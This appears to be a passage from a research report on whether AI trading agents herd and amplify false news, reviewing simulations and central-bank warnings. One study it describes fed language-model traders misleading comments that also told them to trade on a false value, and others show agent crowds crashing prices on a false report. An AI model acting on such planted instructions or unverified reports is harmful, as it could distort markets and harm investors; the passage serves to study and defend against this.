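Despite its headline, the article says the incident didn't involve AI. Like the 2013 Associated Press hack, the incident doesn't show how much of the movement came from automated traders. It also concerned the whole economy at a time of unusual tension, so a false report about one company would probably have a much smaller effect.

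The case is still a useful test for defences. An agent that required a report to appear in two established outlets could have accepted this one, because both CNBC and Reuters carried it. Only checking where Reuters got the story would have shown that both reports came from a single source.

It also shows why a tester should measure decisions and losses separately. Two days later, the president did announce a 90-day pause that excluded China, and share prices jumped. Someone who had bought an index fund because of the false report and kept it would have had a profit by that evening.

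### Whether AI traders react alike

The strongest evidence that models react similarly comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between the share's price and its value could explain. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

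This matters because unrelated errors cancel out in a large group, but shared errors don't. With N models, the variance of the average leftover is:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as N grows, while the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimate the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so adding similar models would remove at most about half the variance. This result is less certain than their significance tests suggest, because all 21 pairs come from the same seven models.

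Ross and colleagues also put language-model traders into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, more language-model traders brought the price closer to the share's true value. But when every agent repeatedly read comments that the share was worth 25–30% less than its stated value, a market made up only of language-model traders had five to seven times the pricing error of one with only random traders. Traders that react similarly can therefore improve or distort prices, depending on the information they receive. However, the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test did not measure the effect of false information alone.

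*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues) provides the main evidence against uniform reactions. In its simulation, AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Programs that had learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when economic conditions were good. Language models never withdrew in good conditions, and behaved differently from one another when conditions were middling.

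This is reassuring about panics that start without bad news, but less so about false news. The language models disagreed when the evidence was mixed and agreed when it was clearly good. A convincing false report may look like clear evidence, and the simulation didn't include one.

Wang and Saxena's results fit this explanation. Their three models reacted alike to the false report of an investigation, but not to the Associated Press hoax. After the false report, 200 agents divided among the three models still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Varying the agents' instructions reduced crashes more than varying their models. When the agents had five investing styles, such as long-term saver or day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs, although 400 still caused one in every run.

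In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond similarly to the same triggers. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she added that investors still use AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in April that the financial system wasn't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened its stability, but that the risk could grow quickly.

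Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee returned to the subject in November and examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. In the same month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, drew attention to traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). These are warnings, not measurements of how agents trade today. The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out whether agents cause herding and whether regulators need a way to stop agents across the whole market.
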